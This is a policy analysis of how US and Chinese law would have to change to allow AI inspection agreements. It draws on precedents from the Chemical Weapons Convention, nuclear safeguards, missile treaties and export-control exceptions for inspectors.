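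When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must notify the plant's owner in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The government then asks for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must grant it if they show, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW selected it properly. They don't need evidence that the company did anything wrong. Obstructing an inspection authorised under the Act is unlawful.

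A member country that suspects a violation can also request a challenge inspection. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bulletin explains, this can happen at any facility, declared or not. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, for which it must show probable cause to suspect a crime. A foreign government's suspicions may not be enough, especially if it won't reveal its intelligence sources. The United States could then breach the treaty even though the owner acted lawfully. An AI agreement would have this problem mainly at undeclared data centres, where suspicion might be the only reason for a visit.

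Congress also barred the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right under the treaty as a condition of receiving a federal contract or other federal benefit. In the *Monsanto* case, by contrast, the company had accepted disclosure of its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. If Congress put the same ban in an AI statute, the Pentagon could not make a laboratory give up its right to demand a warrant in order to win a contract.

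The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that a weapons inspection will turn into a search for pollution. The president can reject individual inspectors, for instance if they might threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision.

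### What a company can hide

Inspectors may examine records, processes and equipment that bear on compliance. Unless the treaty requires it, they may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data, among other things. Chemical inspectors can usually do without research data because they mainly need to know what a plant makes and how much. An AI statute would need a different list of exclusions, because AI inspectors would often need training logs and records of experiments, which may well count as research data.

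The treaty also provides for managed access, which lets the host protect anything sensitive that is unrelated to the inspectors' question. In a challenge inspection, a company can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

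If inspectors suspect that a pesticide maker is producing a nerve agent, the company can protect its secret process by covering the control panel and letting them test the contents of the reactor. The inspectors learn whether a listed chemical is present without learning the temperature, pressure or catalyst. The secured computing clusters that engineers are developing for AI inspections would hide details in a similar way. But AI inspectors would have to reconstruct the size of a training run from records, which is less direct than testing for a chemical.

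Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must limit who sees it. OPCW employees need security clearances to see confidential business information, according to the US Commerce Department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. Inspectors and their hosts can also agree to leave sensitive documents at the plant in a sealed box for the next team.

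Some governments wanted more protection than this. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a right to photocopy inspectors' notebooks at the end of a visit, and the treaty's member states agreed. Amy Smithson, an American arms control researcher, warned in 1999 that inspectors would stop writing down their suspicions if the host could read them (Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*). The OPCW's legal adviser had concluded that the notebooks were inviolable. An AI inspectorate would also have to choose whether to let laboratories read inspectors' notes, because a laboratory couldn't otherwise know whether they contained its code.

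Confidential information also reaches the US government, where competitors could otherwise request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The part of the 1998 Act printed in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts it from such requests. Officials may still share it with the OPCW and other treaty members under the treaty's rules, with committees of Congress, and with federal agencies that enforce any law. The last exception would worry an AI laboratory that feared an export prosecution, because it lets officials use inspection records for purposes unrelated to the treaty.

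An official who wilfully leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the general law on leaks of trade secrets. Congress extended these provisions to the OPCW's staff, who have immunity unless the organisation's director-general waives it. The Senate had already created a way to press the director-general for a waiver. If an OPCW employee wilfully leaks an American company's secrets and causes a loss, the director-general has about nine months to waive immunity. After that, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution until the director-general does so or the matter is settled to the company's satisfaction.

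### Who pays if an inspector steals a secret

If an inspector copies a company's formula and a foreign competitor starts using it, the US government may have to pay the company. In claims for taking property, the 1998 Act treats the actions of OPCW inspectors as actions of the United States for a public purpose (section 6713 of the U.S. Code's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

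The company first notifies the State Department and generally has to wait a year before its claim can proceed, while American diplomats seek redress by other means. If they fail, the company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where it must present enough evidence to support a finding that inspectors took or revealed its information without permission. The government then has to disprove the claim. The company can also sue for ordinary wrongs such as theft of trade secrets, and the government cannot plead immunity in either case. An AI statute with these rules would settle whether the United States must pay when another country's inspector leaks a laboratory's files.

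Shifting the burden of proof helps companies because they can rarely see what an inspector does after going home. Among other things, the court considers whether similar technology appears elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That would be weak evidence in AI, where competing laboratories often develop similar methods independently within months of each other.

After paying, the government tries to recover the money. The attorney general can sue a foreign country that directed its national to steal the information and refuses to cover the cost. An inspector whose conduct made the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on receiving controlled American exports. So do foreign companies that knowingly helped with the leak. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years without American arms, economic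 aid or controlled technology, although the president can waive these sanctions for national security reasons. The State Department must also refuse visas to leakers, their spouses and their minor children.

These sanctions would deter China less than a country that depends on American exports or aid, because the United States already denies China arms and many advanced chips. The compensation rules would help a laboratory more, though a government that accepts unlimited liability for pesticide formulas might hesitate to accept it for AI models.

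### Three years from ratification to the first factory visit

The United States ratified the treaty four days before it took effect, then needed more than three years to prepare for inspections of private industry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies the treaty |
| June 1997 | OPCW inspectors begin visiting American military sites |
| July 1997 | The US declaration of its chemical industry falls due |
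| 21 October 1998 | The Implementation Act becomes law |
| 25 June 1999 | President Clinton divides the work among government agencies |
| 21 July 1999 | The Commerce Department proposes regulations |
| 30 December 1999 | The regulations take effect |
| Spring 2000 | The United States submits its first industry declarations |
| May 2000 | Inspectors visit the first private site |

The government could open its own military sites without waiting for the Act because it did not need a private owner's consent. It needed a statute and regulations to open private plants. Smithson blames the delay mainly on 18 months of neglect and political games between Congress and the White House, followed by a dispute among agencies over who would do what. Once Clinton settled that dispute, the Commerce Department finished the regulations in about six months.

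The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reports that the OPCW had planned to inspect American industry in 1999. Because of the delay, it moved some of those inspections to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits. Several members, including China, France, Germany and Italy, threatened to stop inspections at home until the United States declared its industry. If the United States were as late in complying with an AI agreement, the agreement might not last.

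American officials were unwelcoming even after the necessary laws had passed. The Commerce Department planned to host only one industry inspection at a time, with at least a week between visits, citing staff shortages and the need to protect business information. At one early inspection of a military site, the inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter for their equipment. Their American hosts refused to lend them the right one or let them buy it nearby, because it would not be approved inspection equipment. According to Smithson, the United States consistently received the lowest of the three grades that inspectors gave for cooperation.

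### How many inspections, and has anything leaked?

OPCW teams had completed 100 inspections of American industry by November 2008, about one a month. In *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008), BIS wrote that there had been "no reported loss of proprietary or confidential business information". BIS does not appear to have published a later total, and there are no publicly known leaks from American plants since then.

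BIS leads the American teams that escort the inspectors, so it had an interest in a clean record. A company might also never discover that an inspector had passed on its methods. But the 1998 Act requires the president to tell Congress every year about companies that claim to have lost trade secrets, and companies had a strong financial reason to complain. The record is therefore good evidence that large or obvious leaks were at least rare.

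Companies also seem to have found the standard procedure tolerable. They can help prepare a written facility agreement that specifies what inspectors may examine at a particular site, but by 2025 the United States had requested and approved only two for American facilities. BIS had also made 84 visits by 2008 to help companies prepare. These visits probably did more to protect the companies' secrets than the threat of sanctions did.

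Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention is encouraging for AI inspections that resemble chemical ones, such as counting chips to check a declared total. It is less relevant to inspections of model weights. An inspector who remembers a reactor's temperature would still have to build a plant to use that secret, but someone with suitable computers could run copied weights right away.

### Did the American exceptions weaken the treaty?

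Smithson called the United States "the malignancy in the midst of the CWC" and objected to three provisions in its 1998 Act. The first lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right, so a president who blocked a challenge inspection on this ground would put the United States in breach. The second forbids sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. The third exempts mixtures containing less than 80 per cent of a chemical on the treaty's third list, which covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 per cent.

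She feared that other countries would copy these provisions, and she had some evidence. Two had already told the head of the OPCW that they would adopt the ban on sending samples abroad. Russia and South Korea had repeated, almost word for word, American arguments for limiting the sampling of munitions. Senator Joe Biden warned that the sample ban "opens a huge loophole for countries that may violate" the treaty. Samples can be the strongest evidence of a secret weapons programme, and few governments would trust a suspected country's own laboratory to analyse them.

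The Clinton administration's supporters replied that the president's right of refusal was standard wording to guard against frivolous requests, and that no president would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici answered that a provision nobody meant to use would only encourage other countries to write their own. The treaty also had its own procedure for stopping frivolous requests. American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory to analyse samples on American soil. Smithson pointed out that the OPCW had neither approved nor accredited such a laboratory, so other governments might reject its results.

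The exceptions also had a political purpose. The sample ban began as one of the Senate's conditions for approving the treaty, and without the United States, the inspections would not have covered the world's largest chemical industry. The industry's main trade association supported the treaty and had not asked for the exceptions, so the senators were not simply doing what companies wanted.

The administration's prediction has held so far. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so the president has had none to refuse. But it is impossible to know whether governments would have requested them if they had expected the United States and the countries that copied it to accept. The critics were right about the risk that other countries would copy the exceptions, though routine inspections still went ahead and the damage to them seems to have been modest.

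A right of refusal would do more harm in an AI agreement between two rivals. If the American president could exclude any laboratory on national security grounds, China would want the same right, and each side could exclude the laboratories the other most wanted to inspect. The ban on sending samples abroad is a better model. Negotiators could forbid inspectors to take model weights out of the host country and let them run tests there instead. To avoid the problem with the mobile laboratory, both sides would have to approve the testing equipment before the first inspection.

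### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added one. Governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His government argued that the visits would not catch violators, because biological equipment has many legitimate uses and violators could hide or remove the evidence. It also argued that inspectors could expose American research on defences against biological weapons and the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and that the protocol might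 weaken export controls. The American pharmaceutical industry's main trade association had also opposed random visits.

The draft's supporters, including several American allies, replied that it already provided for managed access and gave the host considerable control over what visitors saw. That control answered part of the objection about business secrets but strengthened the one about cheating, since a violator could use it to keep inspectors away from the evidence. The chemical treaty's negotiators had an easier task, because a test for listed chemicals can reveal a violation without revealing much else. But biological inspectors might find a dangerous microbe in a laboratory that was lawfully developing a vaccine against it.

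Biotechnology companies also had more to lose from a small theft than most chemical companies. A few cells of a valuable microbe can be enough to grow an unlimited supply, much as one copy of a model's weights is enough to make more. The 1998 Act's compensation rules could have served as a template, but compensation would not have undone the theft of a microbe. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference broke up without agreement, and negotiations on the draft never resumed.

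## What did nuclear agreements change in export and secrecy law?

Nuclear inspectors can come across government secrets, such as warhead designs, as well as business secrets like those the chemical industry worried about revealing. The United States has dealt with this mainly by keeping inspectors away from sensitive sites, allowing officials to share some secrets with Russia, and helping design equipment that could check a classified object without revealing anything classified.

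### Leaving out the sensitive sites

In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check that they had not. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, do not have to accept inspections. The United States volunteered for some. Under its original 1980 agreement with the IAEA, it decides which facilities are eligible, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect. Many countries have since signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more kinds of places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust that may contain traces of uranium.

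The United States signed its own Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, although it had no duty to admit IAEA inspectors. The Senate consented on 31 March 2004, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004) welcomed the vote the next day. The implementing law was enacted on 18 December 2006 as half of the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*; the other half concerns nuclear trade with India. According to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*, the protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, ten and a half years after the United States signed it.

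Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the government exclude locations and activities "with direct national security significance" and any associated information. The government has "sole discretion" over when to do so, the Arms Control Association reports. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, said it could deny inspectors access "anytime, anyplace", according to Arms Control Today. If it lets inspectors into a sensitive facility, it can still use managed access to limit what they see. The Senate required the president to certify that suitable managed access procedures were in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*.

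In the 2006 Act, Congress turned part of this discretion into a ban. Officials may not declare any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance, and the IAEA may not inspect such a site. At least 60 days before declaring other sites, the president must send Congress a list and certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. President Obama gave this assurance when he sent Congress the first list, in a message the White House published. The Act doesn't permit anyone to show the IAEA classified information, including Restricted Data, the special category for nuclear weapons information, so Congress had no need to relax any secrecy law.

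The exclusion does little harm to nuclear verification, because the IAEA's main task is to find out whether countries without nuclear weapons are secretly making them, and the United States is known to have them. Susan Burk, a State Department official, defended the American inspections as serving a "political purpose" by showing support for the system. Exclusions would do more harm to an AI agreement that limited training everywhere, because a government might run its largest training project at the sites it excluded. If China could exclude any data centre at its sole discretion, American officials would have little reason to trust the results from the others.

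### Warrants and confidentiality

Congress copied much of the 2006 Act from its 1998 law on chemical inspections. As under that law, officials need an administrative warrant if the owner refuses entry, and they normally apply for it without the owner taking part. The judge must issue it promptly if the government swears that the protocol covers the site and the visit, and explains how the site was selected. The selection must rest either on neutral criteria or on specific evidence suggesting that the owner's reports to the government were wrong. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to five years in prison.

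The Act also lets officials enter without a warrant or consent when the protocol requires access within two hours or less, as far as the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches allows. These visits are typically to another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, because a laboratory can alter a log much faster than a factory can remove a reactor. But Congress didn't specify when the Constitution allows such entry, so a laboratory could challenge an entry in court.

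The Act's confidentiality section is a single sentence exempting information that the government acquires under the Act or the protocol from Freedom of Information Act requests. The Act has none of the 1998 law's provisions on compensation for stolen secrets or sanctions against leakers. American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times, and nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism may not take part. A company with valuable trade secrets would find these rules much less reassuring than those for chemical plants.

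Congress also made it hard for the IAEA to use environmental sampling, one of its main new powers, in the United States. Before inspectors take samples, the president must find that the samples are necessary to help the agency detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons, and that they will not expose anything of direct national security significance. Setting a good example for other countries does not count as necessary.

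### What can leave the country

Export law rarely stops inspectors from sending samples of nuclear material to a foreign laboratory. *Export of IAEA safeguards samples*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, exempts these samples from export licences. Each facility may export up to 100 grams a year of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 combined, and up to 5 kilograms of source material, such as natural uranium. A laboratory can analyse 100 grams of plutonium, but a bomb needs kilograms, so that amount would be of little use to a weapons programme. The 1998 chemical law, by contrast, bans all export of samples.

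An AI agreement could similarly limit how much of a model's weights inspectors may take home, since the model cannot run on a small fraction of them. But the limit would have to apply to all visits combined, because inspectors who took a different tenth of the weights on each of ten visits would end up with the whole model.

Explaining nuclear technology to an inspector falls under a separate set of rules, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, which covers American help with foreign nuclear activities. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the rules also apply when an American company gives covered technology to a foreign employee inside the United States, much like the EAR's rule on deemed exports. Without an exception, a reactor operator might need permission to explain the plant to a Brazilian inspector.

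The Energy Department gives that permission in advance. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* lists activities that need no individual approval, including those carried out "in the course of implementation" of the 1980 agreement between the United States and the IAEA. It also lists the activities of full-time IAEA employees, which helps Americans who work for the agency. The list doesn't mention the Additional Protocol, but the protocol supplements the 1980 agreement, so the permission probably covers visits under the protocol too.

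The permission in Part 810 does not cover "sensitive nuclear technology", meaning non-public information important for designing, building or running plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. The operator of an enrichment plant could therefore explain its inventory records to an inspector but would need specific approval to explain how its centrifuges work. The export exception for chemical inspections is broader and covers most controlled technology related to the site. An AI rule could follow Part 810 by authorising staff to explain training records while requiring individual licences to disclose chip designs.

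### Permission to share secrets with Russia

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia each wanted to know whether the other was dismantling its surplus warheads. The Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle because it let the president share nuclear weapons secrets mainly with military allies. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress allowed the president in 1992 to publish data on the American stockpile if former Soviet states agreed to release theirs. Two years later, Congress repealed that clause and gave the president a broader power to share data in confidence.

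Congress added section 144(d) to the Atomic Energy Act on 5 October 1994. According to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the section lets the president authorise the Energy Department to give another nation the Restricted Data necessary for certain purposes, including "the verification of a treaty". The president must first determine that sharing the data will promote the security of both countries and will not pose an unreasonable risk. The two governments must also conclude an "agreement for cooperation", under which each side protects the other's information.

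Section 144(d) doesn't name Russia, so a president could in principle use it to share data with China. It probably doesn't allow sharing with an international inspectorate, because it mentions only "another nation". A neighbouring provision on defence plans also mentions regional defence organisations, which suggests that Congress named organisations when it wanted to include them.

*U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* (Bukharin and Luongo, 1999) describes the planned inspections. Each country would store the plutonium from its dismantled warheads in sealed containers, and the other's inspectors would check that a container held a warhead component. Under procedures that experts discussed in 1995, inspectors would use radiation detectors to identify the plutonium's grade, estimate its mass and scan its shape. Together these measurements could reveal how a warhead works, so officials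 thought the inspections could not go ahead without an agreement for cooperation. Inspectors could check uranium components without classified data by using seals, weighing the containers and confirming that highly enriched uranium was present.

The United States and Russia broadly agreed on how to protect each other's secrets. In May 1995 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to "strive to conclude as soon as possible" agreements on exchanging data and monitoring storage sites, according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995). But that autumn the Russian government reviewed its policy and stopped all the talks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* reported soon afterwards that the two sides had made no progress in concluding the agreement to protect the data.

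Bukharin and Luongo attribute the failure partly to Russia's approaching presidential election and poor coordination among its ministries. The atomic energy ministry had little interest in the inspections, and the security service resisted them. They also blame American leaders for paying too little attention. Matthew Bunn, an American nuclear security expert, points to Russia's long tradition of secrecy but adds that many American officials were just as reluctant to open their own sites. He argues that the United States never offered Russia enough money or strategic benefit to overcome its reluctance.

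American secrecy law was probably not the decisive obstacle, because Congress had authorised the exchange about a year before the talks collapsed. Even a signed agreement might not have been enough, since the experts had demonstrated promising techniques without agreeing on which measurements to allow. The plutonium inspections never began. In 1996 the two sides demonstrated the unclassified checks on uranium during visits to plants in Tennessee and Siberia, but scientists could study warhead dismantling only through models and hypothetical cases.

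For AI, this suggests that negotiators should find out early whether the other country's security services will accept an exchange. Otherwise Congress might spend months amending a law that the president never has a chance to use.

### Equipment that shows only pass or fail

American officials had known since the 1960s how much an ordinary inspection of warheads would reveal. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes an exercise in which inspectors followed 40 real warheads and 32 fake ones through four American plants and watched the dismantling closely, with nothing hidden. The inspectors learned classified information, but the final report concluded that redesigned buildings and equipment could protect such information.

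In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to design such equipment through the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted the agency to confirm that they had permanently removed plutonium from their weapons programmes, even while its shape or composition was still secret. Besides their own secrecy laws, they had to comply with Article I of the NPT, which forbids nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them. Because the IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, showing them a warhead component could break the treaty.

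Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the designers first looked for an instrument that could make useful measurements but could not detect anything classified. They found none, so they put sensitive instruments behind an "information barrier". The equipment measures the object fully but keeps the readings inside. It compares them with unclassified limits and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes or fails.

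A container of plutonium has to pass three tests:

1. Plutonium is present.
2. There is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons.
3. The mass is above a minimum that the parties have agreed for that facility.

Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and a container holds 3.6. The inspectors see only that it passes, so they learn that it holds more than 2 kilograms but not its exact mass, which might help someone work out the warhead's design.

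Hafemeister suggests that American officials could use such equipment without an agreement for cooperation, because the barrier stops Restricted Data from reaching the inspectors. That is a great advantage after the 1995 failure, but the inspectors learn less from the result. The project's participants considered checking whether each object was a warhead or a particular component and decided that this would create far greater security problems. An object that passed could therefore have been a piece of plutonium that had never been in a warhead.

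Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host may fear that it secretly records the readings, while the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to pass everything. The inspectors can test for rigging with unclassified samples, some of which should fail, but they also need to be sure nobody changes the equipment between the test and the real measurement.

Governments never put the system into use. Rockwood, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, says the parties negotiated a model legal agreement from 1999 to 2001. By the end of that period, they had essentially agreed on initial arrangements for a storage site in each country. Then the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin lost interest. Shea later wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The project closed in 2002.

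In its final report, the project's working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Its members were judging their own work, but scientists later built a prototype with an information barrier and demonstrated it in 2009. This is good evidence that the principle works, though a demonstration is much easier than years of inspections in which one side may be trying to cheat. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that governments could still base new agreements on the model one.

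Russia and the United States also tried to avoid classified measurements by changing the material first. In a separate deal from 2000, each country promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The U.S. State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement 2010 Amendment* (2010) defines a "conversion product" as plutonium that no longer has any property that either side treats as secret. Inspectors could then measure it normally. The Moscow Times reported in November 2025 that Russia had formally withdrawn from the deal. An AI laboratory could similarly remove secret settings from a training log before showing it, but inspectors would have to check that it had removed nothing else.

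### Choosing what a rival may see

Earlier missile inspections needed less elaborate equipment. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the 1991 START I treaty limited long-range nuclear forces. Both gave inspectors immunities similar to those of diplomats, so the host country could not arrest them as spies. The two governments also decided in advance which facts about their weapons to reveal.

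Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which was still legal. Their first stages looked similar, and an SS-20 could fit inside an SS-25's canister. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could measure the neutrons from outside the canister without learning anything critical about the warheads' design. The procedure was too complicated to include in the treaty, so a joint commission worked it out later.

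American inspectors also monitored a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001. They could X-ray large containers leaving the factory and look inside a missile canister eight times a year. The factory's managers did not know which canisters the inspectors would choose, so hiding a banned missile in any of them was risky.

START inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile. The host covered the warheads with an opaque cover that had a bulge for each one, and the inspectors counted the bulges. If there seemed to be too many, the host could show that the extra object was not a warhead by letting the inspectors use a radiation detector. Each side could make ten of these inspections a year.

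The governments could agree to such disclosures fairly easily because they owned the missiles. Under an AI agreement, a government could similarly reveal the number of chips in a military data centre while keeping the work done on them secret. To reveal the number held by a private laboratory, the government would also need the owner's consent or a legal power to compel disclosure.

### Which approach fits which AI secret?

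No single approach would protect everything that an AI inspector might come across.

| AI secret | Approach that fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models adapted for military or intelligence work | Exclude them, but limit the computing power at excluded sites | Each side must accept some computing that it cannot check |
| The number of chips at a military site | Decide to reveal that one fact, as in the missile treaties | The number may reveal military capacity |
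| Closed weights and training code | Use equipment that shows only pass or fail | The result is worthless if the laboratory supplies false files |
| Nuclear weapons information in a model's answers | Show inspectors only a score, or share the data under section 144(d) | Inspectors must trust the score, or wait for an agreement for cooperation |
| What engineers know about a training run | Authorise certain explanations in advance, as in Part 810 | An engineer may reveal too much by mistake |

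Equipment that shows only pass or fail looks most promising for weights and code, which are valuable and easy to copy. But software is harder to check than plutonium in one important way, because a laboratory can falsify a training log, while plutonium's owner cannot change the radiation it gives off. Equipment that only checked that the log's total was below 10²⁵ operations could not detect a false log. To do that, it would have to repeat parts of the training run and compare the results, as in the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe. Inspectors would still need to count the chips to find out whether the laboratory had hidden another run.

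Section 144(d) would be useful only in a few cases, because most AI secrets are unrelated to nuclear weapons. The main case is a test of how well a model could help someone design a bomb. The United States could seek an agreement for cooperation with China to let inspectors see the detailed results, but judging by the experience with Russia, showing them only a score would probably be much quicker to arrange.

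Interviews are the hardest part of an inspection to protect with equipment, because an information barrier cannot filter what an engineer says to an inspector. Governments would have to authorise the answers beforehand under export and secrecy law. An escort could stop an engineer who began to reveal more than was authorised, though perhaps not in time.

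## What would an AI inspection agreement have to change in law?

The US and Chinese governments could each admit a few AI inspectors without passing a law. But to guarantee inspectors access to any relevant data centre for years, even if a company objected or a new leader took office, both would have to change several laws, which in the United States would require Congress to act.

### What American officials can already allow

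An individual licence is the simplest tool. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can name the inspectors, list the files they may see and set conditions, even if an inspector's employer is on the Entity List. If a company has received an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department can exempt particular people from the letter or withdraw it. Commerce did both for Anthropic within 18 days in June 2026.

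BIS has also written standing permissions for governments into § 740.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the section that contains the exception for chemical weapons inspectors. Paragraphs (b) and (c) might help AI inspectors too, when an item needs a licence.

Paragraph (b) covers exports that the US government makes, supports or requests. The text on eCFR offers several routes that could suit an inspection:

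- A US agency may export items itself to carry out a lawful programme with foreign governments or international organisations.
- A company may export items in support of such an agreement. It needs a contract with the responsible agency and a written authorisation that names the recipients and any limits on releasing technology.
- A company may transfer technology if its contract with a US agency provides for this.
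- A company may export items at the written request of the Defense Department or the Energy Department.

The last route looks the quickest, because the Energy Department could write to a laboratory and ask it to show a file to inspectors. Under the first route, an American official could show the inspectors the file herself, much as China's securities regulator hands over audit papers. But an agency may not use this permission just to pass something on for a private company, so the disclosure would have to be part of the government's own programme.

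For the first two routes, the programme must also be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". BIS has decided that NASA's agreements with its partners meet this test, and it could decide the same about AI inspections.

Paragraph (c) covers agencies of "cooperating governments", which are mostly American allies, plus Singapore and Taiwan. The agencies must use the item officially on a cooperating government's territory. This condition fits a file sent to London better than a visit to California, although BIS treats a release to a British official in California as an export to Britain. The paragraph also excludes controlled cybersecurity items, which is a serious gap for testers because Commerce's strongest claim to control Claude Fable 5's output concerned information for cyberattacks.

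| Visitor | Paragraph (b) | Paragraph (c) |
|---|---|---|
| A tester from the UK AI Security Institute | Could apply under a US programme with Britain | Could apply, except to cybersecurity items |
| An inspector from an international agency that includes China | Could apply if the United States has an agreement with the agency | Doesn't apply, because China is not a cooperating government |
| An official from a civilian Chinese ministry | Could apply under an agreement with China, even to AI chip technology | Doesn't apply |

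End-user controls would usually override both paragraphs. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* (§ 740.2) bars the use of a licence exception for any export that the EAR's general prohibitions make ineligible, and those prohibitions cover exports to forbidden users. BIS generally allows no licence exceptions for an organisation on the Entity List unless its entry permits them. The rule on military intelligence probably allows exceptions only for exports that a US agency makes or receives. A Chinese official whose employer is listed would therefore normally need an individual licence.

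BIS could also narrow the choice for allies. The law firm Mayer Brown suggested that BIS might put AI models into 0Y521, the holding category on the control list, where paragraph (c) doesn't apply. British testers could then rely only on exports made by or to a US agency, unless BIS wrote a special exception for the models.

### What Chinese officials can already allow

The Chinese government can allow nearly as much, but no single licence covers everything. The body that designated a state secret can declassify it or agree to show it. The Commerce Ministry can license technology, the Cyberspace Administration can approve data transfers, and the competent authorities can approve disclosure to foreign law enforcement. American audit inspectors started work 24 days after the two sides signed their 2022 agreement, months before China replaced its rules.

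Only two Chinese bodies had to sign that agreement. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, authority over advanced AI in China is spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces. No single American agency is clearly in charge either. Even if both presidents approved an inspection, someone would need the authority to make all of these agencies cooperate.

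### What a lasting agreement would need

An agreement meant to last would need the following provisions. "Executive decision" means officials can act under existing law. The Chinese entries are less certain because China's statutes are often unclear about how much officials may approve.

| Provision | Why it is necessary | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of technology to named inspectors | Separate licences are too slow for visits at short notice | Regulation: a new licence exception | Executive decision for each visit; probably a regulation for standing permission |
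| Relief from end-user controls | An inspector's employer can make even ordinary code off limits | Regulation: exempt the inspectors both sides have approved | Executive decision: lift the ban on US military users for approved inspectors |
| Rules for classified areas | A secret room could hide a forbidden training run | Executive decision to reveal chip numbers; statute to show an international agency nuclear weapons information | Executive decision by the bodies that designated the secrets |
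| Data transfers | Logs and training data may include personal or important data | Executive decision, if the agreement names the data | Executive decision for each approval; statute to make the agreement sufficient by itself |
| Entry to private premises | An owner may refuse | Statute: a warrant procedure | Probably a regulation |
| Liability for leaks | A laboratory can rarely sue a foreign government | Statute: a right to compensation | Probably a statute |
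| Prosecution of inspectors who leak | Inspectors may have immunity | Statute covering foreign and international inspectors, and a treaty clause on waiving immunity | A treaty clause on waiving immunity; existing offences may be enough |
| Protection of staff who answer questions | An authorised answer could still look like espionage | Statute: exempt authorised answers from prosecution | Statute: exempt them from the secrecy, espionage and trade secret offences |

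The American licence exception would require changes to both § 740.11 and § 740.2. BIS could copy the paragraph on chemical inspections in § 740.11 and replace chemicals with AI. But under the July 2026 text of § 740.2, only paragraph (b) of § 740.11 could cover advanced AI chips and their technology on the way to China, which ruled out even the chemical exception. Unless BIS also amended § 740.2, a new AI paragraph would have the same gap, and Chinese inspectors could use it for other items but not for the chip files.

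A self-executing treaty could take the place of some of the American statutes. However, lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create federal crimes or spend public money by itself, so Congress would still have to pass laws to criminalize leaks and fund compensation.

### How long it would take

Executive decisions could take a few weeks or months. The best Chinese example is the audit agreement, under which inspectors started work 24 days after the signing, though the talks before it had lasted for years. The US Bureau of Industry and Security is supposed to resolve export licence applications within 90 days.

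Regulations take longer. The Commerce Department took about six months to write its rules on chemical inspections after the agencies stopped arguing over who would do what. China issued its new audit rules about six months after the 2022 agreement.

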